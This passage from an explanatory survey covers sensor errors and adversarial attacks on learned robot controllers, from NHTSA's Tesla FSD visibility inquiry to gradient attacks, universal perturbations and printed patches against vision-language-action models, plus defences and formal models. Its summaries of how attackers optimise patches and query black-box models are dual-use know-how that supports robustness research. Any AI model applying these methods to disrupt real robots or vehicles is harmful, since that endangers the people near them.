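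On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, it missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

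Tesla introduced this detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, so radar could have provided measurements when the cameras failed, although that does not establish that it would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

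According to the document that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and investigators are examining six more recent incidents that may be related. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Its investigators think the drivers may not have known that visibility was too poor for FSD to handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Another asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

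In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still at the engineering-analysis stage when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it after another Tesla crash in October 2026.

An engineering analysis is an inquiry into a possible defect, so it doesn't establish that poor visibility caused all nine crashes. The crash count also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how far cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. FSD relies heavily on neural networks, but the regulator's documents don't specify which decisions were learned in the versions that crashed. The documents are therefore better evidence about camera-based driving in general than about any particular way of training a policy.

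### Training with faulty sensors

A common remedy is to corrupt the observations deliberately during training. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), working mainly at ETH Zurich, did this in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, plans its steps with a map of the ground's height built from LiDAR or depth-camera data. The map is often wrong outdoors. Tall grass looks like a solid step, snow hides the ground beneath it, and a drifting position estimate shifts the whole map relative to the robot's feet.

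The researchers first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a teacher policy that knew the exact shape of the terrain. They then trained a student policy to copy the teacher's actions using a corrupted terrain map and readings from sensors in the robot's body. Sometimes they added only ordinary noise to the map, and sometimes they shifted it, as a drifting position estimate would, or made it so noisy that it was practically useless. The student had a memory and learned how much to rely on the map. If a foot went through what the map showed as solid ground, the body sensors registered the difference and the robot could keep walking by relying on them instead. The real robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

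The method worked so well partly because the robot had a second source of information that fog and grass don't affect. A policy that receives only a camera image cannot check it by touch. The training also included large errors like those in the real map, not just small independent noise. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard methods for robust reinforcement learning typically focus on small, uncorrelated changes and often overlook structured, spatially correlated ones. They prove that encouraging a policy to visit a wide variety of states during training improves its robustness to structured changes. But their guarantees concern changes in the reward and in how the world responds to actions, so they don't directly cover false observations.

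*RobustVLA* (2025) deliberately corrupts the inputs to vision-language-action models. Random noise, dead pixels, motion blur or changed light often made the original models misjudge where an object ended or how far a task had progressed. The remedy is to train a model with noisy inputs and actions, and to teach it to choose consistent actions whether or not the input is corrupted.

Training a controller to ignore changes in lighting can also teach it to ignore colour differences that it needs to tell the right object from the wrong one. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied defences against lighting changes, including light optimised by an attacker. Simple training on images with altered lighting taught SmolVLA, a small VLA model, to treat colour largely as noise and rely on shape. The model still did well on greyscale images, but in real tasks that depended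 on colour, under ordinary light, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% without the defence. A training method designed to preserve colour information raised the success rate to 95.0%.

### VLA models under changed light and cameras

The most detailed measurements of how natural corruption affects VLA models come from simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up a named item of food. It changed one thing at a time, in seven categories. Three resemble the sensor problems described above: changes to the outside camera's position or field of view, changes to the brightness, direction, colour and shadows of the light, and image distortions such as blur. The other four were the arm's starting position, the layout of the objects, the background and the wording of the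 instruction.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of the ten models completed.

| Model | No change | Camera changed | Light changed | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
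| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |

Across all ten models, changes to the camera reduced success by an average of 62 percentage points, image noise by 40 and changes in lighting by 30. Scores on the original tasks were a poor guide to robustness. UniVLA did almost as well as OpenVLA-OFT on those tasks but nearly always failed after the camera moved. Moving the camera left the arm and objects in place and the image clear, but it changed the viewpoint, as a loose bracket or a knock to the camera would.

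A camera on the robot's wrist seems to help a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT, which has one, lost 11 points under changed light, while the version with only the outside camera lost 27. When Fei and colleagues replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success fell almost to zero, but when they replaced only the outside camera's images, three models still completed 43% to 67% of tasks. For changes of viewpoint, though, the advantage comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers moved only the outside camera and left the wrist camera's view correct. They also write that models without a wrist camera often lost more than 60 points under changed light, but of the three they name, only OpenVLA did; Nora lost 57 and WorldVLA 50.

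Later models do better in some categories. *MambaAct* (2026), which introduces a VLA model designed to generate actions faster, reports success rates of 95.2% under changed light and 73.5% with image noise, using the same seven categories. It also reports different scores for older models than *LIBERO-Plus* does. Under changed light, for example, Nora scores 45.7% in one paper and 31.0% in the other. A gap of nearly 15 points for the same model makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but it is too small to explain a fall from 95% to 4%.

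*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) makes the tests more systematic by extending LIBERO with changes to camera pose, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. When the simulation starts, the camera can be moved along an orbit around the workspace or shifted by fixed amounts that represent increasingly severe misalignment. The policy therefore has to cope with a lasting bias, which is more realistic than a camera that jumps randomly between frames.

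These benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds under changes the researchers chose, not how often such changes occur in a kitchen or a warehouse. A good average can also hide an angle of light at which the robot always fails.

### Planning for the worst case without an attacker

A rare failure becomes routine when there are enough machines. If a dangerous combination of errors has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour, a single robot working 2,000 hours a year has about an 18% chance of encountering it that year. A fleet that operates for a million hours will encounter it 100 times on average. That average holds even if the failures come in clusters, as they may when one foggy morning affects hundreds of cars in the same city.

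Failures this rare are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per 10,000 hours, an engineer needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Those hours must include fog, low sun and dirty lenses in realistic proportions, and the count starts again if a new policy chooses different routes.

Worst-case analysis doesn't require estimating the probability of every combination. The designer only chooses the set of readings B(s) and finds a policy that performs acceptably against the most harmful one. If B(s) leaves out the readings from a sun-blinded camera, the result doesn't cover driving west into the evening sun.

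Critics of this approach object that it makes robots too cautious, and the corridor robot shows why. Suppose a staircase begins one metre beyond the door, and the position sensor is either correct or reads two metres short for the whole trip. The robot starts at eight metres. If it stops when the sensor reads ten, it earns a return of 8.1 when the sensor is correct but falls down the stairs when the sensor reads short. If it stops when the sensor reads eight, it can't fall, but it reaches the door only when the sensor is wrong. A designer who considers only the worst case must choose the second policy, which leaves the robot two metres from the door on nearly every trip.

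Let p be the probability that the sensor reads short on a given trip and C the cost of a fall, measured on the same scale as the return. Stopping at ten gives the higher expected return if

8.1(1 − p) − pC > 8.1p.

With p at 1 in 10,000, the cautious policy is better only if a fall is about 10,000 times as bad as reaching the door is good. That could well be true if the robot might land on someone, but not if the worst outcome is a dented casing. The objection is therefore strongest when failures do little harm or when B(s) contains very rare errors, and much weaker for a car that may hit a pedestrian.

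Needless braking on the road is itself a hazard. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any changes to FSD since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to report the trade-offs, including any change in the number of real hazards missed. On the same day, it closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure suggests that unnecessary braking was tolerable in those cars, but it doesn't show that worst-case design caused the braking or that more caution would be equally harmless.

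Designers can keep the robot from slowing down unnecessarily by making B(s) depend on the conditions, with a wide range of possible errors in fog and a narrow one in clear air. But the robot then has to detect the fog, and in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software detected poor visibility too late or not at all.

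## How does an attacker choose a perturbation against a particular policy?

Fog and mud alter an image regardless of how the policy will respond, but an attacker who has a copy of the policy can search for the alteration that does the most damage. Neural networks make this search easier because they turn pixels into actions through a long chain of simple arithmetic, so anyone with the network's parameters can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. In the simplest attacks, the attacker uses this calculation once. The strongest attacks involve planning several steps ahead.

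### One step along the gradient

The first attacks on learned policies used a method from image classification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the images that trained policies received while playing four Atari games.

Suppose for simplicity that a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and that the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker can raise the output most, by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel out. The Atari policies received four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. If all the weights have the same size m, the chosen signs change the output by 28,224εm, while random signs typically change it by only 168εm, because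 the sum of random changes grows with the square root of their number.

A real network isn't a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for small changes. The slope of the output with respect to each pixel, the gradient, takes the place of the weights. Huang and colleagues treated the policy's most probable action as the correct one, defined a loss J that grows as that action becomes less probable, and took a single step:

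x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ).

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, this attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. Brightness levels in the usual 8-bit image format are about 0.004 apart, so the altered images become identical to the originals when stored that way. An ordinary 8-bit camera would therefore round the attack away, and the attacker would have to change the values after that rounding, inside the computer.

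The researchers also tried changing only a few pixels by a large amount, which lowered scores the most. In Pong, one such perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the paddle missed. An attacker without the victim's parameters could compute the perturbation on another policy trained for the same game. Perturbations computed this way were less effective, especially if the other policy came from a different learning algorithm, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

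### Moving the action further

A single gradient step makes the usual action less probable but does not control which action replaces it. A robot arm that should move ten millimetres to the left might move eleven instead, which would hardly be a failure. A stronger attack takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one, to search for the false observation s̃ that moves the action as far as possible from the intended one. For a policy that outputs a single action, the attack maximises the distance ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ over s̃ in the allowed set B(s).

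*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack of this type on OpenVLA. The model represents each part of a movement as a numbered token, and tokens with distant numbers generally stand for very different movements. The attack therefore pushes the numbers as far as it can from the correct ones. A variant acts only on the three components that set the direction of the robot's hand. When Xu and colleagues repeated both attacks in simulation, OpenVLA failed 92% to nearly 100% of its tasks.

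Distance is still only a rough measure of damage, because two very different actions can both be right. A robot can pass a post on either side. To measure damage directly, the attacker needs the action value Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in the true state s and then continuing with the policy. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, write this attack as a search for the false state in B(s) that minimises

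Σ_a π(a|s̃)Q(s,a).

This is the best choice only if Q already accounts for later attacks. An attacker who calculates Q from normal operation learns how much return the robot loses by taking one wrong action and then receiving correct observations. The robot can lose much more if the attack continues.

### Choosing the moment

Many attackers can't corrupt every observation, and each false one gives somebody another chance to notice the attack. The difference between the highest and lowest Q in a state shows how much a wrong action there could reduce the return. In the corridor, the difference is 10 at the door but only 0.9 one metre before it, where a wrong action delays the robot by one step. The attacker therefore does best to wait until the robot reaches the door.

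In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a textured sphere in the robot's workspace for the whole task. The program that designs the sphere's surface gives exponentially more weight to errors late in the task, on the reasoning that an arm only has to be roughly in position at first and needs precision at the end. This is a sensible guess for putting a peg in a hole, though a robot can also fail early, for example by knocking over a glass on the way.

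### The attacker's own decision problem

Rules of this kind become unnecessary if the attacker can plan. Suppose that the policy π no longer changes and uses only its latest observation. The attacker chooses the false state s̃ but not the action a, so the probability of reaching the next state s' is an average of the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) over the controller's possible actions:

P̃(s'|s,s̃) = Σ_a π(a|s̃)P(s'|s,a).

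The controller's expected reward for the step is a similar average, and the attacker's reward is its negative:

R̃(s,s̃) = −Σ_a π(a|s̃)R(s,a).

Both expressions depend only on the present state and the false state. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary MDP in which showing s̃ is the action, as Sun and Zheng point out. With the same discount factor, the attacker's return is exactly the negative of the controller's. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, some fixed rule for choosing s̃ from s is optimal from every starting state, so the attacker needs neither memory nor randomness. The value of each state to the attacker satisfies

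Ṽ(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of [R̃(s,s̃) + γ Σ_s' P̃(s'|s,s̃)Ṽ(s')].

Attacks based only on the present action leave out the second term, the value of where the robot goes next. For example, a delivery robot at a fork can turn left into a long corridor, which earns a reward of 6 on delivery, or right onto a shortcut past a staircase, which earns 10. At the staircase it must keep right, because turning left means a fall and a reward of −50. This example omits discounting because there are only two decisions.

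The robot turns right at the fork with probability 0.9 if its reading is correct. The attacker can make the shortcut look blocked, which lowers this probability to 0.1, or unusually clear, which raises it to 1. At the staircase, the robot always keeps right if its reading is correct, but a false reading makes it turn left half the time. The expected reward with the false reading is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20.

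| Reading at the fork | Chance of turning right | Return if readings at the stairs are correct | Return if the attacker strikes at the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 9.6 | −17.4 |
| Shortcut looks blocked | 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Shortcut looks clear | 1.0 | 10.0 | −20.0 |

An attacker who wants the largest change in the present action makes the shortcut look blocked, which lowers the probability of taking it by 0.8. But most trips then take the safe corridor, and the robot's return is still positive. Making the shortcut look clear raises the probability by only 0.1 and by itself would help the robot, but combined with the attack at the stairs it does the most damage. An attacker who can corrupt only one reading should wait and corrupt the one at the stairs.

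Reinforcement learning can find such plans by trial and error, usually in a simulator, without the attacker writing down the probabilities. Sun and Zheng report that a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues used this to train an attacker and a controller alternately, each against the other, but they consider the method too computationally demanding for large problems, such as Atari games played from raw pixels. One reason is probably that the attacker's action is a whole image, which for Huang and colleagues' policies would mean choosing 28,224 numbers at every step. The optimal solution of the attacker's MDP is by definition at least as harmful as any other attack within B(s), but a badly trained attacker may do less damage than a single gradient step.

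If the controller remembers past observations, the attacker's state must also include the contents of that memory. If the number of attacks is limited, the state must include a counter. The derivation also assumes a fixed π, which the attacker doesn't have if the controller continues to learn. Sun and Zheng assume that the attacker fully knows the environment and the policy. This is reasonable for studying the worst case, but few real attackers know that much.

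### One pattern for every image

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each observation. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every image. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested such patterns on five behaviour-cloning algorithms. Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs an action directly, while LSTM-GMM adds a memory and can represent several likely actions at once. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and picks the best one. Diffusion Policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions, and VQ-BeT assembles movements from a learned set of short segments.

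The attacker uses the trained network and a set of demonstrations to find the pattern δ that makes the network imitate the expert as badly as possible on average, as measured by the loss its developers minimised in training. No pixel may change by more than 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 16 of 256 brightness levels. The attack perturbed the images from a front camera and a wrist camera but left the arm's readings of its own position correct. The three simulated tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The table shows the percentage of 150 trials that succeeded without and with the attack.

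| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| IBC | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Kalra and colleagues report that the attacks reduced success, averaged over the five algorithms, by at least 65% on every task. On Lift, the effect varied widely between algorithms, and IBC lost only seven points. Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC is less sensitive to a fixed pattern because of how it compares candidate actions. They may be right, but the evidence comes only from Lift. IBC almost never succeeded at the other two tasks even without an attack, so its tiny losses there aren't evidence of robustness. The results for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT on Lift also varied a great deal between runs, with standard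 deviations of about 35 points.

Lift tolerates the most error of the tasks, because an arm can be slightly off and still pick up a cube, whereas a nut has to line up with its rod. This may explain why perturbations of the same size left Diffusion Policy with a 47% success rate on Lift but a rate near zero on the harder tasks.

Random noise within the same limit did much less harm to most of the policies. On the Can task, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 99% of trials with random noise and in none with an optimised pattern. The comparison slightly favours the optimised pattern, which can change every pixel by the full limit, while random noise changes pixels by about half the limit on average. It seems very unlikely that this factor of two explains the whole gap, especially as the researchers made the pattern on a separately trained copy of the policy, without using the victim's parameters.

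Patterns made on such copies don't always work. On Lift, Diffusion Policy still succeeded 97% of the time against a pattern made on a copy, compared with 47% when the attacker had its exact parameters. On Can, patterns made for Diffusion Policy transferred well to other algorithms, reducing the success rate of vanilla behaviour cloning to 1%, LSTM-GMM to 11% and VQ-BeT to 50%. Patterns made for the other four algorithms often transferred poorly to Diffusion Policy, which still succeeded 87% to 93% of the time on Square. All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into a list of features. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether this shared design explains the transfer.

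Their largest transfer result on Lift was a relative loss of 88%, when a pattern made for IBC reduced LSTM-GMM from 95% to 11%. But random noise alone reduced LSTM-GMM to 41%, so much of the loss reflects the fragility of this policy rather than how well attacks transfer.

### Patches and objects aimed at VLA models

An attacker usually can't directly alter the image data of a robot in a kitchen or a factory, but may be able to leave a printed patch on the table. Because the patch is physically present, it is debatable whether it falsifies the observation in the SA-MDP sense. It can completely change a small area of the image, whereas the attacks on Atari policies and cloned policies mostly made small changes across the whole image.

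*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can use information from inside the model but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task. The patch must then work for the rest of the task without further changes. The attacker places it on the part of the image that the model weights most heavily in relation to the instruction. The attacker searches for patch content that shifts this weight away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards a sharply curved path. The goal is to make the task fail, not to produce a particular movement.

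Xu and colleagues' attack needs less access because it uses the encoders' parameters but not the much larger network that chooses actions. Their patch disrupts the features that the image encoder produces and how those features relate to the instruction. All the patches they examined, including those made with the earlier methods, looked somewhat like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance because the arm occupies a large part of almost every training image.

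*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to make the robot take a chosen action, such as staying still or moving forward. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to keep the patch looking natural. The attack works with either full access to the VLA model or access only to its output actions. With only the actions, the attacker submits many candidate patches and compares the responses. The default limit is about 200,000 queries per patch. That many queries would be hard to hide from the operator of a working robot, but an attacker who owned an identical robot could run them privately.

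Yang and colleagues also rely on outputs alone. They optimise the surface of a sphere with a radius of three centimetres to cause failure, and place it among the objects on the table. Attackers can also use light, as Watanabe and colleagues do by optimising the lighting in their study of SmolVLA. A spotlight has the practical advantage of leaving nothing behind in the workspace.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Aim | Simulated result | Result on a real robot |
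|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed from early frames | Internal model information, first 30 frames | Failure | OpenVLA failed 73% to 91% of tasks | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| Patch against the encoders | Encoder parameters | Failure | OpenVLA failed all tasks, OpenVLA-OFT 65%, π0 46% | None |
| Natural-looking patch | Full access, or actions only | Chosen action | OpenVLA failed all tasks with full access, 86% with actions only | Demonstration on one task |
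| Textured sphere | Outputs only | Failure | Average success of π0 and RDT fell by 31% to 40% | Transfer rate of 81% to 82% |

The best physical measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who tested two tasks: putting a bottle into a pot and moving a toy tiger between two bowls. They ran 50 trials of each task with and without their printed patch. With the patch, the success rate fell by 60 percentage points in the first task and 50 in the second, drops far too large to be chance. However, they did not test an ordinary printed picture of the same size, and such pictures can cause failures too. In simulation, Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised, normal-looking patch.

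Xu and colleagues included a similar control and found that optimised patches caused many more failures than random noise. Both kinds of patch covered about 5% of the image. Random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 47%, while the optimised patch raised it to 100%. For π0, random noise raised the rate from 15% to 19%, while the optimised patch raised it to 46%. The attack rates that Wang and colleagues and Han and colleagues report for their simulations count every failed task, including tasks that the robot would have failed anyway.

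A failed task also doesn't show that the robot performed the action the attacker had chosen. Han and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the share of steps that match the chosen action, but the table gives failure rates. Their demonstration on a real arm gives more direct evidence of control. The arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket and stopped when the researchers placed the printed patch in view. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. They label some other results "physical", but those runs took place in the simulator, using patches made on a model trained on recordings of real robots.

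The transfer rate for the sphere presumably compares its effect on a real two-armed robot with its effect in simulation, so it is probably not a failure rate. Yang and colleagues also report that success fell to about 2% in simulated scenes with random lighting and unrelated objects. Those scenes are difficult even without the sphere, so the figure reflects the lighting and clutter as well as the sphere.

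### When the camera moves

A flat patch looks different from different angles. An 18-centimetre square turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears only nine centimetres wide, and distance, blur and reflections change its appearance further. A patch optimised on one still image may depend on fine details that these changes remove, so it can mislead the policy in one frame but not the next as the camera moves. A robot that chooses a new action several times a second may be able to correct most of the resulting errors, but perhaps not one that has already made it drop an object.

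Attackers try to prevent this by optimising over many views. Han and colleagues use frames from several runs of the robot, and Yang and colleagues vary the texture's rotation, size and brightness during optimisation. A sphere's outline is also round from every direction, although a camera captures only part of its surface.

The physical tests with patches mostly avoided the hardest case, in which a fixed camera and a moving wrist camera both see the same patch. Wang and colleagues mounted their patch on a rigid support, roughly facing an overhead camera, and Han and colleagues used a single fixed camera. For models that also have a wrist camera, Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch, because they couldn't keep one patch correctly aligned in both views while the arm moved. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 therefore assume that each camera sees a different patch, which isn't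 possible with a single sheet of paper. They acknowledge this limitation but think it may have weakened their attack, since they couldn't optimise the patch as the cameras would really record it.

### Retraining the image encoder

Simple image processing does little against these patches. Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each image before the model received it, and the average failure rate in simulation fell only from 81.0% to 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring. An attack that has to survive printing and a camera lens can't depend only on the finest details, which blurring removes.

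Xu and colleagues propose retraining the image encoder instead. They generate patches throughout training and teach the encoder to produce the same features for a patched image as the original encoder produced for the clean one. A second training goal keeps the new encoder's features for clean images close to the original encoder's, so the rest of the VLA model doesn't need to change. The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rate across the four groups of simulated tasks.

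| Patch in the image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 66% |
| Patch that maximises the error in the action | 97% | 78% |
| Patch that changes the hand's direction | 97% | 61% |

Retraining almost eliminates the harm from random patches and lowers performance by less than two points when there is no patch. It also helps against the two older attacks, whose patches it didn't use in training. But a robot that fails two-thirds of its tasks on average is still unusable, and the failure rate varies widely by type of task. Against Xu and colleagues' own patch, the retrained model failed 39% of the tasks that test spatial relations and 91% of the long ones, where an error at any stage can ruin the result. An attacker who obtains the retrained encoder can also optimise a new patch against it,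 so testing with a patch made before the retraining overstates how well the defence works.

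## How do the three sources differ, and which formal model fits each?

The counterfeit satellite signals in the Gulf are spoofing, but they affect a tanker that nobody is targeting much as environmental interference would. The right model for an error depends more on how the error behaves than on who caused it.

The most important difference is whether the error depends on the policy. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a different policy and puts it back in the same place under the same conditions. With fog, a dirty lens or jamming aimed at someone else, the reading is as wrong as before. The policy affects how often such errors occur only by determining where the robot goes, as with the delivery robot that drives west into the evening sun. In a targeted attack, the error changes because the attacker computes a new one for the new policy.

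Other errors depend on the place, the time or earlier readings, or on nothing. Errors also differ in size, shape, duration, the number of sensors they affect, and whether they occur during or after training.

| Source | Error depends on | Size and shape | Sensors reached | Duration | Attacker's knowledge | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise | Nothing | Small, random | One | One reading | No attacker | Training and operation |
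| Reflection or stray magnetic field | Place | Large but repeatable | One | While the robot is there | No attacker | Training and operation |
| Fog | Place and time | Missing and invented points | Cameras and LiDAR | Minutes to hours | No attacker | Training and operation |
| Miscalibrated sensor during demonstrations | Nothing | Constant offset | One | Until repair | No attacker | Training |
| Jamming aimed at someone else | Place and time | No position, or a drifting estimate | Every input based on satellites | Often hours | Nothing about this robot | Mostly operation |
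| Slow satellite drift aimed at one car | Time | Grows steadily | Every input based on satellites | Minutes | The car's route | Operation |
| Replay of old readings | Earlier readings | Any recorded value | Those the attacker recorded | As long as the replay runs | Past readings | Operation |
| Printed patch | Policy, until printing | Large, in a small part of the image | Cameras that see it | Until removal | Policy or its outputs | Operation |
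| Computed image noise | State and policy | Small, on every pixel | Cameras | Chosen moments | Policy | Operation |

The patch is a mixed case because an attacker computes it from the policy, but once placed on the table, it stays the same even if the developer replaces the policy.

Errors within the same size limit can do very different amounts of harm. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained policies for four simulated walking robots and then corrupted the readings. They compared random noise with an attacker that had learned from the policy's behaviour, limiting the error in each component to ε in both cases. The table shows the average return over 50 runs.

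| Simulated robot | Limit ε | Correct readings | Random noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

The negative returns mean the attacker made the robots run the wrong way. The comparison somewhat favours the learned attack, because the researchers report its strongest result from several settings. They also didn't test a constant offset, so the table doesn't show how much harm a persistent error does when it isn't tailored to the policy.

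### Four errors in the corridor

Let s be the corridor robot's true position, o the reading, and t the number of steps since the error began. Random sensor noise gives

o = s + η,

where η is a fresh random number at each step. Even tiny noise does serious harm here, because the policy moves forward whenever the reading is below ten. At the door, symmetric noise puts half the readings below ten, so the robot soon rolls past, and its expected return at the door falls from 10 to about 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 9.5 metres solves this as long as the noise stays below half a metre.

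A reflecting surface gives

o = s + b(s),

where b(s) is the error at position s. If b is −2 metres between nine and eleven metres and zero elsewhere, the robot reads eight at the door and doesn't stop until it reaches 12 metres. The lower threshold doesn't help. A reading of eight now means either eight metres, where the robot should move, or ten, where it should stand still, so no rule based on the latest reading alone can be right in both places.

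If a spoofer lets the reading drift by k metres per step, it becomes

o = s + kt.

With k = −0.2, a robot at the door reads 9.8 after one step and moves to eleven metres. It stays there until the drift brings the reading below ten again, so it moves forward a metre every five steps. Its readings stay between 9.8 and 10.6 while its true position gets further from the door.

A targeted attacker chooses the reading from the policy:

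o = the s̃ in B(s) that minimises Σ_a π(a|s̃)Q(s,a),

where Q includes the effect of later attacks. Lowering the threshold to 9.5 defeats an attacker who can shift the reading by only 0.1 metres. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.6 metres would adapt, either by showing 9.4 at the door or by showing 9.6 at nine metres so that the robot stops early.

### What each model can express

A POMDP describes the sensors by a fixed probability O(o|s) of reading o when the state is s. For random noise, O might be a bell curve centred on s. For the reflection, O gives probability 1 to the reading s + b(s). The drift changes the reading for a given position at every step, but a designer can keep O fixed by adding the current offset e to the hidden state. The reading is then s + e, and e changes by k per step. With such additions, a POMDP covers most environmental interference and any spoofing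 that follows a schedule regardless of the policy.

In a robust MDP, the robot observes its true state, and the worst case is taken over the effects of its actions. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in physical parameters such as mass or length. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and a forward move fails up to 30% of the time. A robot two metres short of the door can still expect a return of at least 7.4, compared with 8.1 on a dry floor. It arrives later but stops in the right place because it observes its true position, whereas the sensor that read two metres short reduced the return to zero.

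An SA-MDP suits the targeted attacker. Its worst-case guarantee also covers the other errors, as long as B(s) contains every reading they produce.

### Can a POMDP describe an adversary?

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP in 2020, they argued that a POMDP could not describe the problem, because fixed observation probabilities cannot capture a worst case. In 2021, however, they proved that if the adversary follows a fixed rule, the controller faces an ordinary POMDP in which that rule sets the observation probabilities.

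One demonstration used a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could shift the reported position by one square. The policy that was best without an adversary repeatedly ran into a trap under attack. A standard POMDP solver then found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned almost the full reward. But the adversary in this test kept its old rule, while a real one could look for a new attack on the new policy.

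A smaller example shows how much that response can matter. A robot stands one metre to the left or right of a door, with equal probability, and has one move. The attacker chooses which side the sensor reports. If the attacker always reports the wrong side, the robot faces a simple POMDP and can reach the door every time by doing the opposite of what the reading suggests. If the attacker notices this and switches to reporting the correct side, the same policy misses the door every time. A robot that ignores the reading and tosses a coin reaches the door half the time, whatever the attacker does.

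The 2020 claim is therefore right about any single POMDP. An SA-MDP amounts to a family of POMDPs, one for each rule the adversary might follow, and a policy's score is its return in the POMDP where it does worst. Zhang and colleagues call this a kind of "robust" POMDP and distinguish it from earlier models of that name that take the worst case over the dynamics.

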